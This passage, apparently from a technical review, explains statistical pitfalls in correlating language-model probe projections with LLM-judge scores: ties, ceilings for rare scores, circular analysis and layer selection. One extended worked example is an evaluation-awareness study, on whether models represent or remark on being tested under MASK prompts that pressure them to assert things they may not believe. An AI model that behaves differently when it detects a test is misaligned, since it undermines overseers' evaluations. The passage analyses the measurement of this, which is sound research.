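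The length of a model's reasoning is easier to record but harder to interpret. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found small positive rank correlations, between 0.16 and 0.30, between the length of reasoning models' written traces and the time people took on the same visual puzzles. Models also wrote much more when they failed. In the four models with the most data, failed attempts had an average log length 1.5 to 3.1 standard deviations above that of successful ones. A long trace may therefore mean that the question demands a lot of reasoning, or that the model is stuck. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, report that strong models often keep exploring after they have reached the right answer, and that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tends to give up early on hard problems and write less.

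Human difficulty ratings are based on either people's opinions or their performance. Opinions differ. *OpenSIR* (2025) reports agreement of 0.67, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), when its researchers ranked sets of five maths problems from easiest to hardest. For ratings based on performance, researchers use item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of test questions from people's results.

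Hidden states hold a lot of information about performance-based difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models. The best probes predicted how difficult competition maths problems were for human contestants with a ρ of 0.88. For GSM8K problems, with difficulty estimated from other language models' results, the best ρ was 0.58. The two figures come from different problems, so the gap could be due to the problems rather than to whether difficulty was measured for humans or language models.

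A later study, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), removed that uncertainty by using the same set of competition problems for both targets (difficulty for students and the model's own success rate).

| Model | ρ, difficulty for students | ρ, model's own success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 0.84 | 0.58 |
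| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Part of the gap must be noise, because GPT-OSS made only five attempts per problem and its estimated success rate could therefore take only six values. But the Qwen models made 50 attempts per problem, and their gap was still more than 0.2. For GPT-OSS, more reasoning effort weakened the link between hidden state and success but barely changed the link between hidden state and difficulty for students. This matters for judge scores because a hidden state can correlate strongly with a fixed property of the question (ρ above 0.8) but much more weakly with what the model does with the question.

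Training a model to reason does not seem to help a probe predict a question's difficulty before the model answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) uses mathematics, coding and SAT problems to compare reasoning models with matched models that lack this training. Probes on the last prompt token were no better at predicting human-scaled difficulty in the reasoning models than in the matched ones. The clearest differences appeared later, in how hidden states moved while the models wrote their answers.

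Difficulty labels described as human annotations may themselves be LLM-judge scores. Lee, Yin and colleagues trained their probe on the difficulty levels in the DeepMath dataset and describe those levels as manually annotated. According to *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), GPT-4o assigned the levels using guidelines from Art of Problem Solving, a maths-education company. Lee, Yin and colleagues checked that models' accuracy falls as the labelled level rises, which gives the labels some behavioural support whoever assigned them.

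Difficulty and reasoning demand are different properties. The birth year of a minor politician is hard to produce but takes no working out, while the pencil question is easy but does require some. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found a related difference. It computed a difference in means between trivia questions that a model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, so the labels came from the model's behaviour and no judge graded the questions. The resulting direction also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. It was close to chance on GSM8K, so it does not carry over from factual recall to problems that need several steps.

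The measure closest to Hong and colleagues' own idea of memorisation is the accuracy a model loses when a problem's details change:

drop(*q*) = P(correct on the original) − average P(correct on the altered versions)

Suppose two models both reliably solve a word problem, but one solves 48 of 50 versions with new numbers and the other solves only 20. GPT-4o's score for the problem is the same in both cases. GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems, could be used to measure such drops in accuracy. Hong and colleagues used it to measure how steering affects average accuracy, but they do not report whether problems with higher projections lose less accuracy when their numbers change. Those problems should lose less if the direction represents reasoning as Hong and colleagues define it, at least among problems whose originals the model gets right.

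With only 100 arithmetic problems, this would be a narrow test, and the new numbers would have to be about as easy to calculate with as the old ones. Researchers could extend the idea beyond arithmetic by changing facts instead of numbers. In the lease question, the landlord could return the subtenant's rent. The breach would then stand, but a model that only recognised the pattern would probably still answer no.

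## What a rank correlation can and cannot show

Even with a good rubric, very different patterns of projections and scores can produce the same ρ. Only some of these patterns fit the claim that a model represents a property by degrees.

### Spearman's ρ for six questions

Take six invented questions with projections onto a reasoning direction and a judge's scores from 0 to 1.

| Question | Projection | Judge score | Projection rank | Score rank |
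|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.35 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 3.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 3.1 | 0.95 | 4 | 5.5 |
| F | 4.4 | 0.95 | 6 | 5.5 |

A and B have the same score, so they share the first two places and each gets the average rank, 1.5. E and F share the last two places and get 5.5. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks:

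ρ = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*b* − *b̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*b* − *b̄*)²)

where *a* is a question's projection rank, *b* is its score rank, and *ā* and *b̄* are the averages, both 3.5 here. The top of the fraction is 13.5 and the two sums of squares are 17.5 and 16.5, so ρ = 13.5/√(17.5 × 16.5) = 0.79.

Many textbooks give a shortcut, 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a question's two ranks and *n* is the number of questions. The shortcut is exact only when there are no ties. It gives 0.80 here, which is close enough. But if a judge gave 95% of a large set of items a zero and the rest the same positive score, the shortcut would give about 0.43 for a projection unrelated to the scores. Judge scores usually contain many ties, so researchers need the full formula.

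Kendall's tau-b, the main alternative, compares questions in pairs. The six questions form 15 pairs, two of which (A with B, E with F) are tied on the score. Of the other 13, the projection and the judge agree on the order of 11 and disagree on two (B with C, D with E). Tau-b divides the difference between agreements and disagreements by the number of pairs, adjusted for ties: (11 − 2)/√(15 × 13) = 0.64. Tau-b is usually closer to zero than ρ on the same data, so a tau-b of 0.64 in one study can mean as much agreement as a ρ of 0.79 in another.

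### What ranks leave out

Because ρ uses only ranks, it ignores scale. If F's projection were 4,400 instead of 4.4, ρ would still be 0.79. This makes ρ robust to outliers and convenient when the two measures have different units, as a projection and a judge score do. It also means ρ does not measure calibration. Even a ρ of 1 would not show that a projection of zero corresponds to a score of 0.5, or that equal steps in score correspond to equal steps in projection.

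A rank correlation also can't show whether the projection rises steadily with the score or jumps from one level to another. Suppose six questions have scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and projections of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03. Both lists are in the same order, so ρ is exactly 1, even though nearly all of the increase in projection happens between the third question and the fourth.

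ρ can be 0 even when two quantities are strongly related, if the relation rises and then falls, or the reverse. For example, if five questions have projections of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and scores of 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, ρ is 0 although the projection completely determines the score. Heidari and colleagues note this weakness and so also report mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, whatever the shape of the relation.

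### How two groups alone can give 0.75

A projection can also have a high ρ if it only sorts questions into two groups. Suppose every question in the upper group has a higher projection and a higher score than every question in the lower group, but within each group the projection is unrelated to the score. Let *p* be the share of questions in the upper group, and assume for now that no two scores are tied.

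1. Divide every rank by the number of questions, so that ranks run evenly from 0 to 1. With many questions, their variance is 1/12.
2. The lower group fills the ranks from 0 to 1 − *p*, so its average rank is (1 − *p*)/2. The upper group fills the rest, and its average rank is 1 − *p*/2. The gap between the averages is 1/2 for any *p*, in both the projection ranks and the score ranks.
3. Within the groups, the two sets of ranks do not vary together. All of their covariance comes from the gap between the groups, and it equals *p*(1 − *p*) × 1/2 × 1/2 = *p*(1 − *p*)/4.
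4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance of 1/12:

ρ = 3*p*(1 − *p*)

An even split gives 0.75, an 80/20 split gives 0.48, and a 90/10 split gives 0.27, although the projection separates the groups perfectly in all three cases.

Ties raise these values. If the judge uses only two scores, one for each group, the variance of the score ranks falls from 1/12 to *p*(1 − *p*)/4 while the covariance stays the same. The result is

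ρ = √(3*p*(1 − *p*))

which is 0.866 at an even split. A judge who uses several levels, some more often than others, gives a value in between. If *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the shares of questions at each level, and no level straddles the two groups, the value is 3*p*(1 − *p*)/√(1 − Σ*t*³).

The same argument works for *k* groups of equal size. If the projection puts the groups in the right order but is unrelated to the score within each, ρ is 1 − 1/*k*² when all scores are distinct and √(1 − 1/*k*²) when the judge gives every item in a group the same score.

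| Number of equal groups | ρ, all scores distinct | ρ, one score per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.866 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.943 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.968 |
| 5 | 0.960 | 0.980 |

Sorting questions into three equal groups, in the right order, is therefore enough for a ρ of almost 0.9. The effect of such a coarse ordering is easier to see with Kendall's tau. With two equal groups and no tied scores, the projection correctly orders every pair of questions from different groups, but only half of the pairs from the same group. About half of all pairs come from different groups, so tau is about 0.5.

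### Reading 0.840 and 0.752

The reasoning-direction study found correlations of 0.840 for LLaMA and 0.752 for Mistral. Both are within the range that two equal groups can produce, 0.75 to 0.866, even with no order within either group. Hong and colleagues do not report how many questions fell into each group or received each score, so the two correlations alone cannot establish a spectrum.

The two models differ somewhat here, however. Separating two equal groups could produce a ρ of 0.840 only if the scores were heavily concentrated, with about 47% of all questions at a single level in each group. If the study's chart does cover 50 questions at each of its twelve score levels, each level holds about 8% of them. Five levels lie below the cut-off of 0.5 and seven above it, so *p* is 7/12, and a projection that only separated the two groups would have a ρ of 0.73. If the jump were between 0.6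 and 0.7 instead, with six levels on each side, ρ would be 0.753, which is almost exactly Mistral's figure and the highest value any single jump could produce.

It is also possible to estimate how much order within the groups the reported figures would require. If the groups are perfectly separate and the correlation within each is *r*, then

ρ = 3*p*(1 − *p*) + *r*(1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*))

For an even split, ρ is 0.75 + 0.25*r*, so the order within the groups can add at most 0.25. With twelve equal levels, allowing for ties, *r* would be about 0.40 for LLaMA and 0.08 for Mistral. If the groups overlap, *r* would have to be somewhat higher to produce the same ρ.

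If the sample was balanced in this way, LLaMA's correlation of 0.840 is therefore evidence against a single jump, but not evidence for a steady rise. The additional order could come from a third group. For example, questions with a score of 0 could have much lower projections than all the others, while the projection is otherwise unrelated to the score. Mistral's 0.752 gives almost no reason to prefer a spectrum to two groups.

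### Analyses that could reveal a spectrum

The most direct check is to compute ρ separately among the reasoning questions and among the memory questions, which distinguishes a pure two-group pattern from a noisy steady rise with the same overall ρ. Both values are zero for the two-group pattern and clearly positive for the steady rise. For instance, if projections and scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (the standard model of a noisy straight-line relation) with an overall ρ of 0.75, ρ is about 0.54 within both the upper and lower halves of the scores.

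The average projection at each score level shows where the rise happens. If the averages for 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 are nearly equal, and those from 0.6 upwards are equal but much higher, the average jumps between 0.4 and 0.6. Averages can also mislead. Suppose every question has a projection near either 2 or 5, and the share near 5 grows gradually from 10% at a score of 0 to 90% at a score of 1. The average then rises smoothly from 2.3 to 4.7, although no question has a projection in between.

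A plot of every question's projection against its score would reveal the two bands. Hong and colleagues chart projections against scores, which is more relevant to their claim than the two values of ρ. Their text does not give the average projection at each score level or the correlation within either group. These figures would show how steadily projections rise with score and how much individual questions depart from that trend.

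Isotonic regression can summarise such a plot. It fits the best curve that never falls (or never rises) and assumes nothing else about the shape, so a jump appears as a steep step between two flat stretches. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fits such a curve to a pair of measures used to choose a layer of a language model. The measures had a ρ of only −0.147 in one model, and the paper uses the curve to help argue that each measure adds information the other lacks. For a reasoning direction, the same method would show whether the fitted projection keeps rising between the extremes.

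### When nearly every score is zero

Low correlations should be interpreted as carefully as high ones. In the evaluation-awareness study, a direction separates test prompts from real user requests with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer, but its projections barely correlate with the judge's scores.

Heidari and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from MASK, which puts a model under pressure to assert something it may not believe. They chose MASK because it gives a model more reason to remark on being tested than maths problems do. Six models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, each wrote three outputs per prompt. GPT-5.4 scored the outputs from 0 to 3, where 1 means weak or ambiguous hints of awareness and 2 means explicit awareness. It was instructed to choose the lower category if uncertain.

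The judge gave a 0 to at least 93.9% of every model's outputs and a 1 to most of the rest. At each layer, the study computed ρ between the projection at the last token of the prompt and the judge score. A higher projection means that a prompt looks more like ordinary use, so ρ should be negative if awareness leads to verbal remarks.

The largest absolute value at any layer of any model was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B. Heidari and colleagues compared the peaks with those of randomly drawn directions. The peak exceeded the random baseline in only two models, Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124). (An appendix gives Olmo3-7B's peak as no more than 0.15, which would make its margin smaller.) In the other four models, the random directions had higher peaks.

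The study interprets these results as a real disagreement between what a model represents and what it writes. It argues that if the direction captured what drives the remarks, ρ would be clearly different from zero "even with most judge scores at zero". Whether that is true depends on how many scores are positive, which differs greatly between the six models.

### The ceiling for rare positive scores

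To find the ceiling, treat the judge's score as having two values, zero and positive, and let *q* be the share of positive scores. The AUROC here compares outputs that have positive scores with outputs that have zeros. (For the evaluation-awareness direction, where awareness should go with lower projections, one would first reverse the sign of the projection.)

With ranks running from 0 to 1 again, the average projection rank of the positive outputs exceeds that of the zeros by AUROC − 1/2. A useless projection has an AUROC of 1/2 and a gap of 0, while a perfect one has an AUROC of 1 and a gap of 1/2, as in the two-group case. The covariance between the projection ranks and a 0-or-1 label for positive scores is therefore *q*(1 − *q*)(AUROC − 1/2). Dividing by the standard deviations of the label, √(*q*(1 − *q*)), and of the ranks, √(1/12), gives

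ρ = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3*q*(1 − *q*))

The first factor measures how well the projection ranks the outputs. The second depends only on how common positive scores are, and it is the highest ρ that any projection can reach.

| Model | Positive scores | Highest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.17% | 0.07 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.30% | 0.20 |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.23% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.27% | 0.39 |
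| Qwen3-8B | 5.43% | 0.39 |
| Olmo3-32B | 6.10% | 0.41 |

Nemotron3-49B's ρ was bound to fall below 0.19 because only five of its 3,000 outputs had a positive score. Even a projection that ranked all five above every other output would have reached only 0.07. In most of the other models, the highest possible ρ is 0.31 or more, so Heidari and colleagues are right to expect a visibly non-zero ρ from a perfect probe. But a ρ of 0.188 indicates a much stronger relation when the maximum is 0.39 than when it is 1.

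Qwen3-32B's peak of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, compared with 0.67 for its random baseline. Olmo3-7B's peak of 0.159 corresponds to about 0.76, compared with 0.70. So the ceiling explains why the correlations are small in absolute terms, but not why the evaluation-awareness direction does little better than random ones. The peaks are also absolute values. If ρ was positive at the peak layer, Qwen3-32B's AUROC in the predicted direction would be 0.26, not 0.74.

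As an approximation, the formula treats scores of 1, 2 and 3 as equal, but scores above 1 are so rare that separating them would not change any ceiling in the table at two decimal places. The formula also assumes that the sample is large and that every output has its own projection. That last assumption fails when researchers read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, because the three outputs for a prompt then share one projection.

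### How the study paired prompts and outputs

Outputs from the same prompt share a projection, which lowers the highest possible ρ. If one of a prompt's three outputs mentions a test and the other two do not, the projection cannot rank the first above the others. Qwen3-32B had 158 positive outputs. If each came from a different prompt, even the best ranking of the prompts would leave 316 zeros among the positives, and the highest possible ρ would fall from 0.39 to 0.34.

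The study's appendix on the correlations describes pairing each of a prompt's three outputs with a projection, which gives 3,000 pairs per model. Its appendix on the judge describes one pair of numbers per prompt, which gives 1,000 pairs. The difference matters because combining the three outputs changes the share of scores that are zero. If the 158 positive outputs came from 158 different prompts, and the researchers averaged each prompt's three scores, 15.8% of prompts would have a positive score and the correlation's ceiling would be about 0.63.

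Averaging would also suit the question better. The projection is a property of the prompt, so it can at most predict how likely the model is to mention a test in response. Three outputs per prompt give only a rough estimate of that likelihood, and sampling more would make the estimate more precise.

Heidari and colleagues also read the hidden state at the last token of the response, which gives each output its own projection and avoids the problem of shared projections. The correlations still stayed close to the random baseline. This supports their conclusion that the weak relation is not simply due to reading the hidden state before the model writes anything.

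### Comparing models and judges with different shares of zeros

The ceiling complicates comparisons between stages of training. The study computed ρ for Olmo3 checkpoints saved at several stages. For both model sizes, the peak ρ was at most 0.05 in the base model and at most 0.15 in the final reasoning version, which the study describes as a small increase in how closely the projections track the judge's scores.

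However, the share of positive scores also rose, from about 0.5% to 3.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model, which raises the maximum possible ρ from 0.12 to 0.31. If the peak values of ρ equaled the reported limits, ρ was about 40% of its maximum before the additional training and about 50% after it. Most of the apparent increase could therefore come from the larger share of positive scores.

The study's second set of grades, from 0 to 100, does not have the low ceiling on ρ. For these grades, Heidari and colleagues dropped the instruction to prefer lower scores. Between 57% and 67% of the scores for the further-trained Olmo3 models were now positive, and most of these were close to 98. With such scores, ρ could reach about 0.85, but the highest value was 0.169, in Olmo3-32B. That corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.60, so the relation itself was weak.

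The new scores vary more than the first set, which was almost constant, but they mostly measure something other than evaluation awareness. When the researchers read 80 outputs that had scored 0 on the first scale and at least 75 on the second, only four explicitly mentioned evaluation. The others typically discussed the role or instructions that the prompt had given the model. There is little reason to expect a direction for evaluation awareness to correlate with those scores.

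Mutual information also has a maximum, the uncertainty in the judge's scores, which is very low when nearly all the scores are zero. Heidari and colleagues report mutual information below 0.04 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) for every model. Their score distributions imply a maximum of about 0.21 nats for Qwen3-32B but only about 0.014 for Nemotron3-49B, ignoring estimation error. A low value was therefore guaranteed for Nemotron3-49B but informative for Qwen3-32B, as with ρ.

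Counts of insurance claims pose the same problem. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) examines data on 40,284 Spanish policyholders. About 94% had made no claim on their car insurance, and 91% had made none on their home insurance. The correlation between the two numbers of claims was 0.0031, and the highest attainable value was about 0.17. In one of the paper's simulations, the estimates averaged 0.35 and the maximum was 0.40, so a correlation that looks moderate was nearly as strong as possible.

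Arends and colleagues define ρ by comparing pairs of observations and do not rescale it for ties, so its ceiling is lower than that of the usual formula, which uses averaged ranks. For a projection without ties and a score that is zero for 95% of items and distinct for the rest, their ρ can reach at most 0.14, while the usual ρ can reach 0.38. A paper that compares ρ with its ceiling therefore needs to use the same definition for both.

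Reporting the AUROC alongside ρ avoids much of this difficulty. A projection with an AUROC of 0.75 has a ρ of 0.43 if half of the scores are positive, 0.19 if 5% are, and 0.04 if 0.17% are. Because the AUROC stays the same, researchers can compare it across models that verbalise awareness at different rates. But it has to measure how well the projection predicts the judge's scores. The AUROC above 0.7 in the evaluation-awareness study instead measures how well the direction separates MASK prompts from user requests.

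AUROC is still imprecise when there are few positive outputs. With only five, a projection unrelated to the scores would have an AUROC between about 0.25 and 0.75 in 95% of samples, even if the outputs were independent. The sensible conclusion is that the Nemotron3-49B data are too limited to show whether the projection is related to the scores.

### The range of the items

The choice of items affects ρ even without ties. In the bivariate normal example, ρ was 0.75 over all questions but 0.54 within either half, although the underlying relation was the same. The questions in each half differ less from one another, so the same amount of noise disturbs their order more. Because of this effect, known as restriction of range, a within-group ρ below the overall value is not evidence against a spectrum unless it is close to zero.

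The evaluation-awareness study correlates projections with scores only within MASK, which restricts the range because every MASK prompt comes from a test. If the model represents nearly all of them as tests, the remaining differences in projection may be small and mostly unrelated to whether a response mentions being tested. Adding ordinary user requests would widen the range, and would probably raise ρ if the judge gave almost all the responses to them a zero. But the increase could come entirely from the difference between the two sources, which the AUROC for separating them already measures. The correlation within MASK is a stricter check, and is more relevant to predicting whether a particular response will mention being tested.

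A balanced sample from MMLU-Pro, by contrast, tends to raise ρ if most of the benchmark's scores lie close together. Drawing 50 questions from every level then gives the extremes more weight than they have in the benchmark, which widens the spread of scores. The two studies use different items and have different score distributions, so the gap between 0.84 and 0.19 does not by itself show that language models represent reasoning demand much better than evaluation awareness.

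### Confidence intervals and very small *p*-values

A confidence interval shows how far ρ might have differed with another sample of questions. Bootstrapping is a simple way to get one, and it needs no formula for the effect of ties:

1. From the *n* questions, draw *n* at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep each question's projection and score together.
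2. Rank the drawn questions again and compute ρ.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Arends and colleagues tested bootstrapping on simulated samples of 150 pairs with many zeros. On average, the bootstrap's estimate of the standard deviation of their own estimator closely matched the estimator's actual variation between samples. They did not test the bootstrap for ρ on averaged ranks.

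The bootstrap should resample whole questions or prompts. In the evaluation-awareness study, this means drawing prompts and keeping each prompt's three outputs together. Drawing outputs individually would treat three responses to one prompt as independent evidence and would usually make the interval too narrow. Very rare scores are still a problem. If Nemotron3-49B's five positive outputs came from five different prompts, about 0.7% of the bootstrap samples would contain none of them, leaving every score the same and ρ undefined.

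Hong and colleagues do not give confidence intervals for the correlations. For 600 questions, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.81 to 0.87 for LLaMA and 0.71 to 0.79 for Mistral. LLaMA's interval lies above the 0.753 that a single jump could produce in a balanced sample, while Mistral's includes it. The approximation ignores ties, so a bootstrap of the original questions would be more accurate. Either interval would reflect only the chance selection of questions, with the direction, the layer and the judge's scores held fixed.

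The *p*-value is much less interesting. It is the probability of getting a ρ at least this far from zero if projection and score were unrelated. With a large sample, almost any relation gives a small *p*-value. For all 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a ρ of 0.03 would have a *p*-value of about 0.001, even though the projection ranks would account for less than 0.1% of the variation in the score ranks. Gong and colleagues report *p* < 0.001 for their correlation of −0.147 and correctly call it weak. About 500 pairs are enough for a correlation of that size to reach such a *p*-value.

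The dispute over the reasoning-direction study is whether its projections relate to GPT-4o's scores as a spectrum or as a division into groups. The reported *p*-values of 10⁻¹⁶¹ and 10⁻¹¹⁰ don't settle this, because they are evidence only that some relation exists, which is not disputed. In a sample of 600 questions, a projection that divided them into two equal groups and was unrelated to the score within each group would have a *p*-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

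## Building and testing a direction on the same scores

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o's scores twice, first to sort MMLU-Pro questions into the two groups used to compute the direction, and then to evaluate the projections. This procedure alone produces some agreement, because a difference in means always points from one group's average towards the other's. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they use one set of brain scans both to choose a region and to test it, which they call circular analysis or double dipping.

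The usual remedy is to test the direction on held-out questions, which were not used to build it or choose the layer. Hong and colleagues report no held-out questions for the two correlations in either the first version or the published one. Both versions mention separate validation and test sets only for the steering experiments, which used the validation sets to choose the steering strength.

The study builds and tests the direction on the same questions, which can make the direction look better than it is. Held-out questions would fix that, but the test would still use the same GPT-4o rubric.

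### How much reusing the questions adds

Each question contributes to its own group's average, so it pulls the direction slightly towards its own hidden state. To see how much correlation this creates, suppose random labels split *n* questions into two equal groups, so there is no real relationship to find.

The answer depends on how the hidden states vary. Let Σ be their covariance matrix. Its trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances along all axes, and tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the principal axes (perpendicular directions along which the variation is uncorrelated). The effective dimension is

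*D* = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

*D* is the full number of dimensions if all axes have the same variance, and close to 1 if one axis has nearly all the variance. Three axes with variances of 4, 1 and 1 give *D* = 6²/18 = 2.

1. The two group averages differ by chance. The squared length of their difference, *r*, is about 4 tr Σ/*n*.
2. The gap between the groups' average projections onto *r* is *r* · *r* (before dividing by the length of *r*), so it is also about 4 tr Σ/*n*.
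3. Within each group, the variance of the projections is about 4 tr(Σ²)/*n*.
4. With equal groups, the squared correlation between label and projection is the square of half the gap, divided by that same square plus the within-group variance:

(2 tr Σ/*n*)² / ((2 tr Σ/*n*)² + 4 tr(Σ²)/*n*) = *D*/(*n* + *D*)

The correlation that arises from random labels is therefore about √(*D*/(*n* + *D*)).

LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so *D* cannot exceed 4,096. With 12,000 questions, that maximum would give a correlation of 0.50. But hidden states usually vary far more along some axes than others, which makes *D* much smaller. If *D* is 100, the correlation is 0.09 for 12,000 questions and 0.45 for 400.

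When the groups really differ, the chance correlation does not simply add to the true one. The table below assumes 100 equally variable dimensions. In its last two columns, the true group averages are two standard deviations apart, and the best possible direction would have a correlation of 0.71.

| Questions used to build the direction | Random labels, same questions | Real difference, same questions | Real difference, new questions |
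|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 12,000 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When a direction is built and tested on the same 32 questions, a real difference gives almost the same result as random labels, and it takes a test on new questions to distinguish them. Reusing the questions hardly affects the result when there are 12,000 of them. Small contrast sets, which are common in this literature, therefore need held-out tests much more than large benchmarks do.

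Trained probes can overfit more than a difference in means. If hidden states vary in all 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier with no limit on its weights can usually fit random labels for almost 8,000 texts without error.

Reusing questions probably explains little of LLaMA's correlation of 0.84. The study seems to have built the direction from all of MMLU-Pro, along with four other benchmarks, which further reduce the influence of any one question. The correlation probably covers only about 600 questions, but this does not affect the chance correlation, because *n* is the number of questions used to build the direction. If the study had built the direction from those 600 alone, the chance correlation for *D* = 100 would be 0.38.

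Reuse also has little effect on the order of projections within each group. Questions scored 0.6 and 1 had the same label when the direction was built, so reuse shifts their projections the same way and by similar amounts. Correlations within the reasoning group and within the memory group would therefore be informative even without new questions.

### New questions under the same rubric

Suppose GPT-4o's scores and the direction both depended only on whether a question contains digits. If a researcher built the direction on half of MMLU-Pro and tested it on the other half, ρ would be just as high on the new questions. This would show that the direction predicts GPT-4o's scores on questions not used to build it, but not that the scores or the direction measure reasoning.

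To get round this, researchers have to change the judge, the rubric or both, and each change removes a different kind of dependence:

- Another judge with the same instructions removes errors peculiar to GPT-4o, but keeps the half point for numbers. The human ratings in the published version of the study are of this kind, because the raters followed GPT-4o's prompt.
- Another rubric with the same judge removes the point rules, but keeps GPT-4o's habits as a grader. The logical-reasoning scale from ADeLe would do this, since GPT-4o also assigned its levels.
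- A behavioural measure, such as the accuracy a model loses when a problem's numbers change, replaces both.

Hong and colleagues' data would also allow a simple test of a direction built without GPT-4o's scores. Researchers could compute the direction from the four ungraded benchmarks alone and then correlate its projections with the MMLU-Pro scores. None of the questions used to build the direction would be used to test it. A high ρ could still reflect calculation rather than reasoning in general, but it would no longer follow from how researchers built the direction.

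The evaluation-awareness study avoids both kinds of reuse. Heidari and colleagues took their 16 prompt pairs from earlier work, and none came from the datasets they used to test the direction. They used the judge only after the direction was complete. A high correlation in that study would have been much harder to dismiss as circular.

### The best of many layers

Researchers usually compute a direction at every layer and report the layer with the best result. Even if every projection is unrelated to the scores, some layer will do better than the others by luck. This lucky advantage grows with the number of options tried and shrinks with the number of questions.

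| Options tried | Typical best absolute ρ, 100 questions | Typical best absolute ρ, 600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 32 (one per layer) | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 640 (32 layers, four token positions, five prompts) | 0.32 | 0.13 |

These values are medians for projections that are unrelated to the scores and independent of one another. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so 32 real layers offer fewer chances of a high ρ by luck than 32 independent projections would. Selection could account for much of a ρ of 0.3 with 100 questions, but it can't account for a ρ of 0.84 with 600.

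In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) built directions for six diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text instead of adding one token at a time. Each direction was the difference in means between programs that passed their tests and programs that failed. They checked whether projections onto it ranked passing attempts above failing ones at the same problem. They always tested a direction on problems not used to build it, but they chose the layer with the highest AUROC on those same test problems. They list the lack of a further holdout as a limitation.

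For DiffuCoder-7B, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.842 on 95 attempts at 19 problems. With so few attempts, the best of 32 unrelated layers would typically reach about 0.65, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. But it could easily explain the probe's lead over the model's own confidence, a simpler measure calculated from its output probabilities. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.838 and doesn't require choosing a layer. Miglani and colleagues sensibly claim no consistent advantage for the probe.

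Their results also suggest that a peak's location is less reliable than its height. When they reconstructed the layer-by-layer curves from result summaries, the peak moved to a different layer in five of the six models, while the lowest and highest of the six peaks changed by only about 0.01. Differences in how the two analyses normalised the final hidden states may explain some of the movement.

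If the reported result is a maximum over layers, the baseline must also be a maximum over layers. Miglani and colleagues shuffled the pass and fail labels but kept the fitted scores fixed, so they did not rebuild the direction or choose the layer again for each shuffle. This makes the baseline too easy to beat, and they make no claims of statistical significance from it.

Heidari and colleagues use a stricter baseline for their correlations. At each layer, they drew one random direction for each of ten random seeds and took the highest result across seeds. Random directions therefore get ten attempts to the evaluation-awareness direction's one. If that direction were no better than random, it would have the highest of the eleven peaks in about one model in eleven. It had the highest peak in two of the six models. If the models were independent, two or more would happen by luck about 10% of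 the time, so this is slight evidence of a real relation.

Heidari and colleagues' baseline for classification is weaker because it averages the AUROCs of random directions over seeds at each layer. That average is bound to be near 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either direction. The spread across seeds is more informative, and they report that it is narrow, which suggests that random directions rarely reach 0.7, a level every model's best layer exceeded. The proper comparison would still be with the highest AUROC that a random direction achieved at any layer.

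### A procedure with three sets of questions

A clean test keeps building, choosing and testing apart:

1. Group the questions by source and template. Assign whole groups to a building set, a selection set or a test set.
2. Using the building set, compute a direction for every layer, token position and prompt format under consideration.
3. Using the selection set, compute ρ for each direction and keep the best option. Fix all other choices now, including the sign of the direction.
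4. Using the test set, compute ρ once, with a bootstrap interval.
5. Shuffle the scores across all the questions and repeat steps 2 to 4, including the choice of layer. Do this several hundred times.
6. Replace the directions in step 2 with random ones, and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the real scores. Do this several hundred times too.

Splitting by template keeps near-copies of a problem in the same set. A random split of GSM-Symbolic would instead put versions of nearly every problem in all three sets. A direction that had picked up features of those particular problems would then seem to work on new problems.

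Step 4 includes the word "once" for a similar reason. Researchers who change the prompt and test again after seeing a disappointing ρ have started using the test set for selection.

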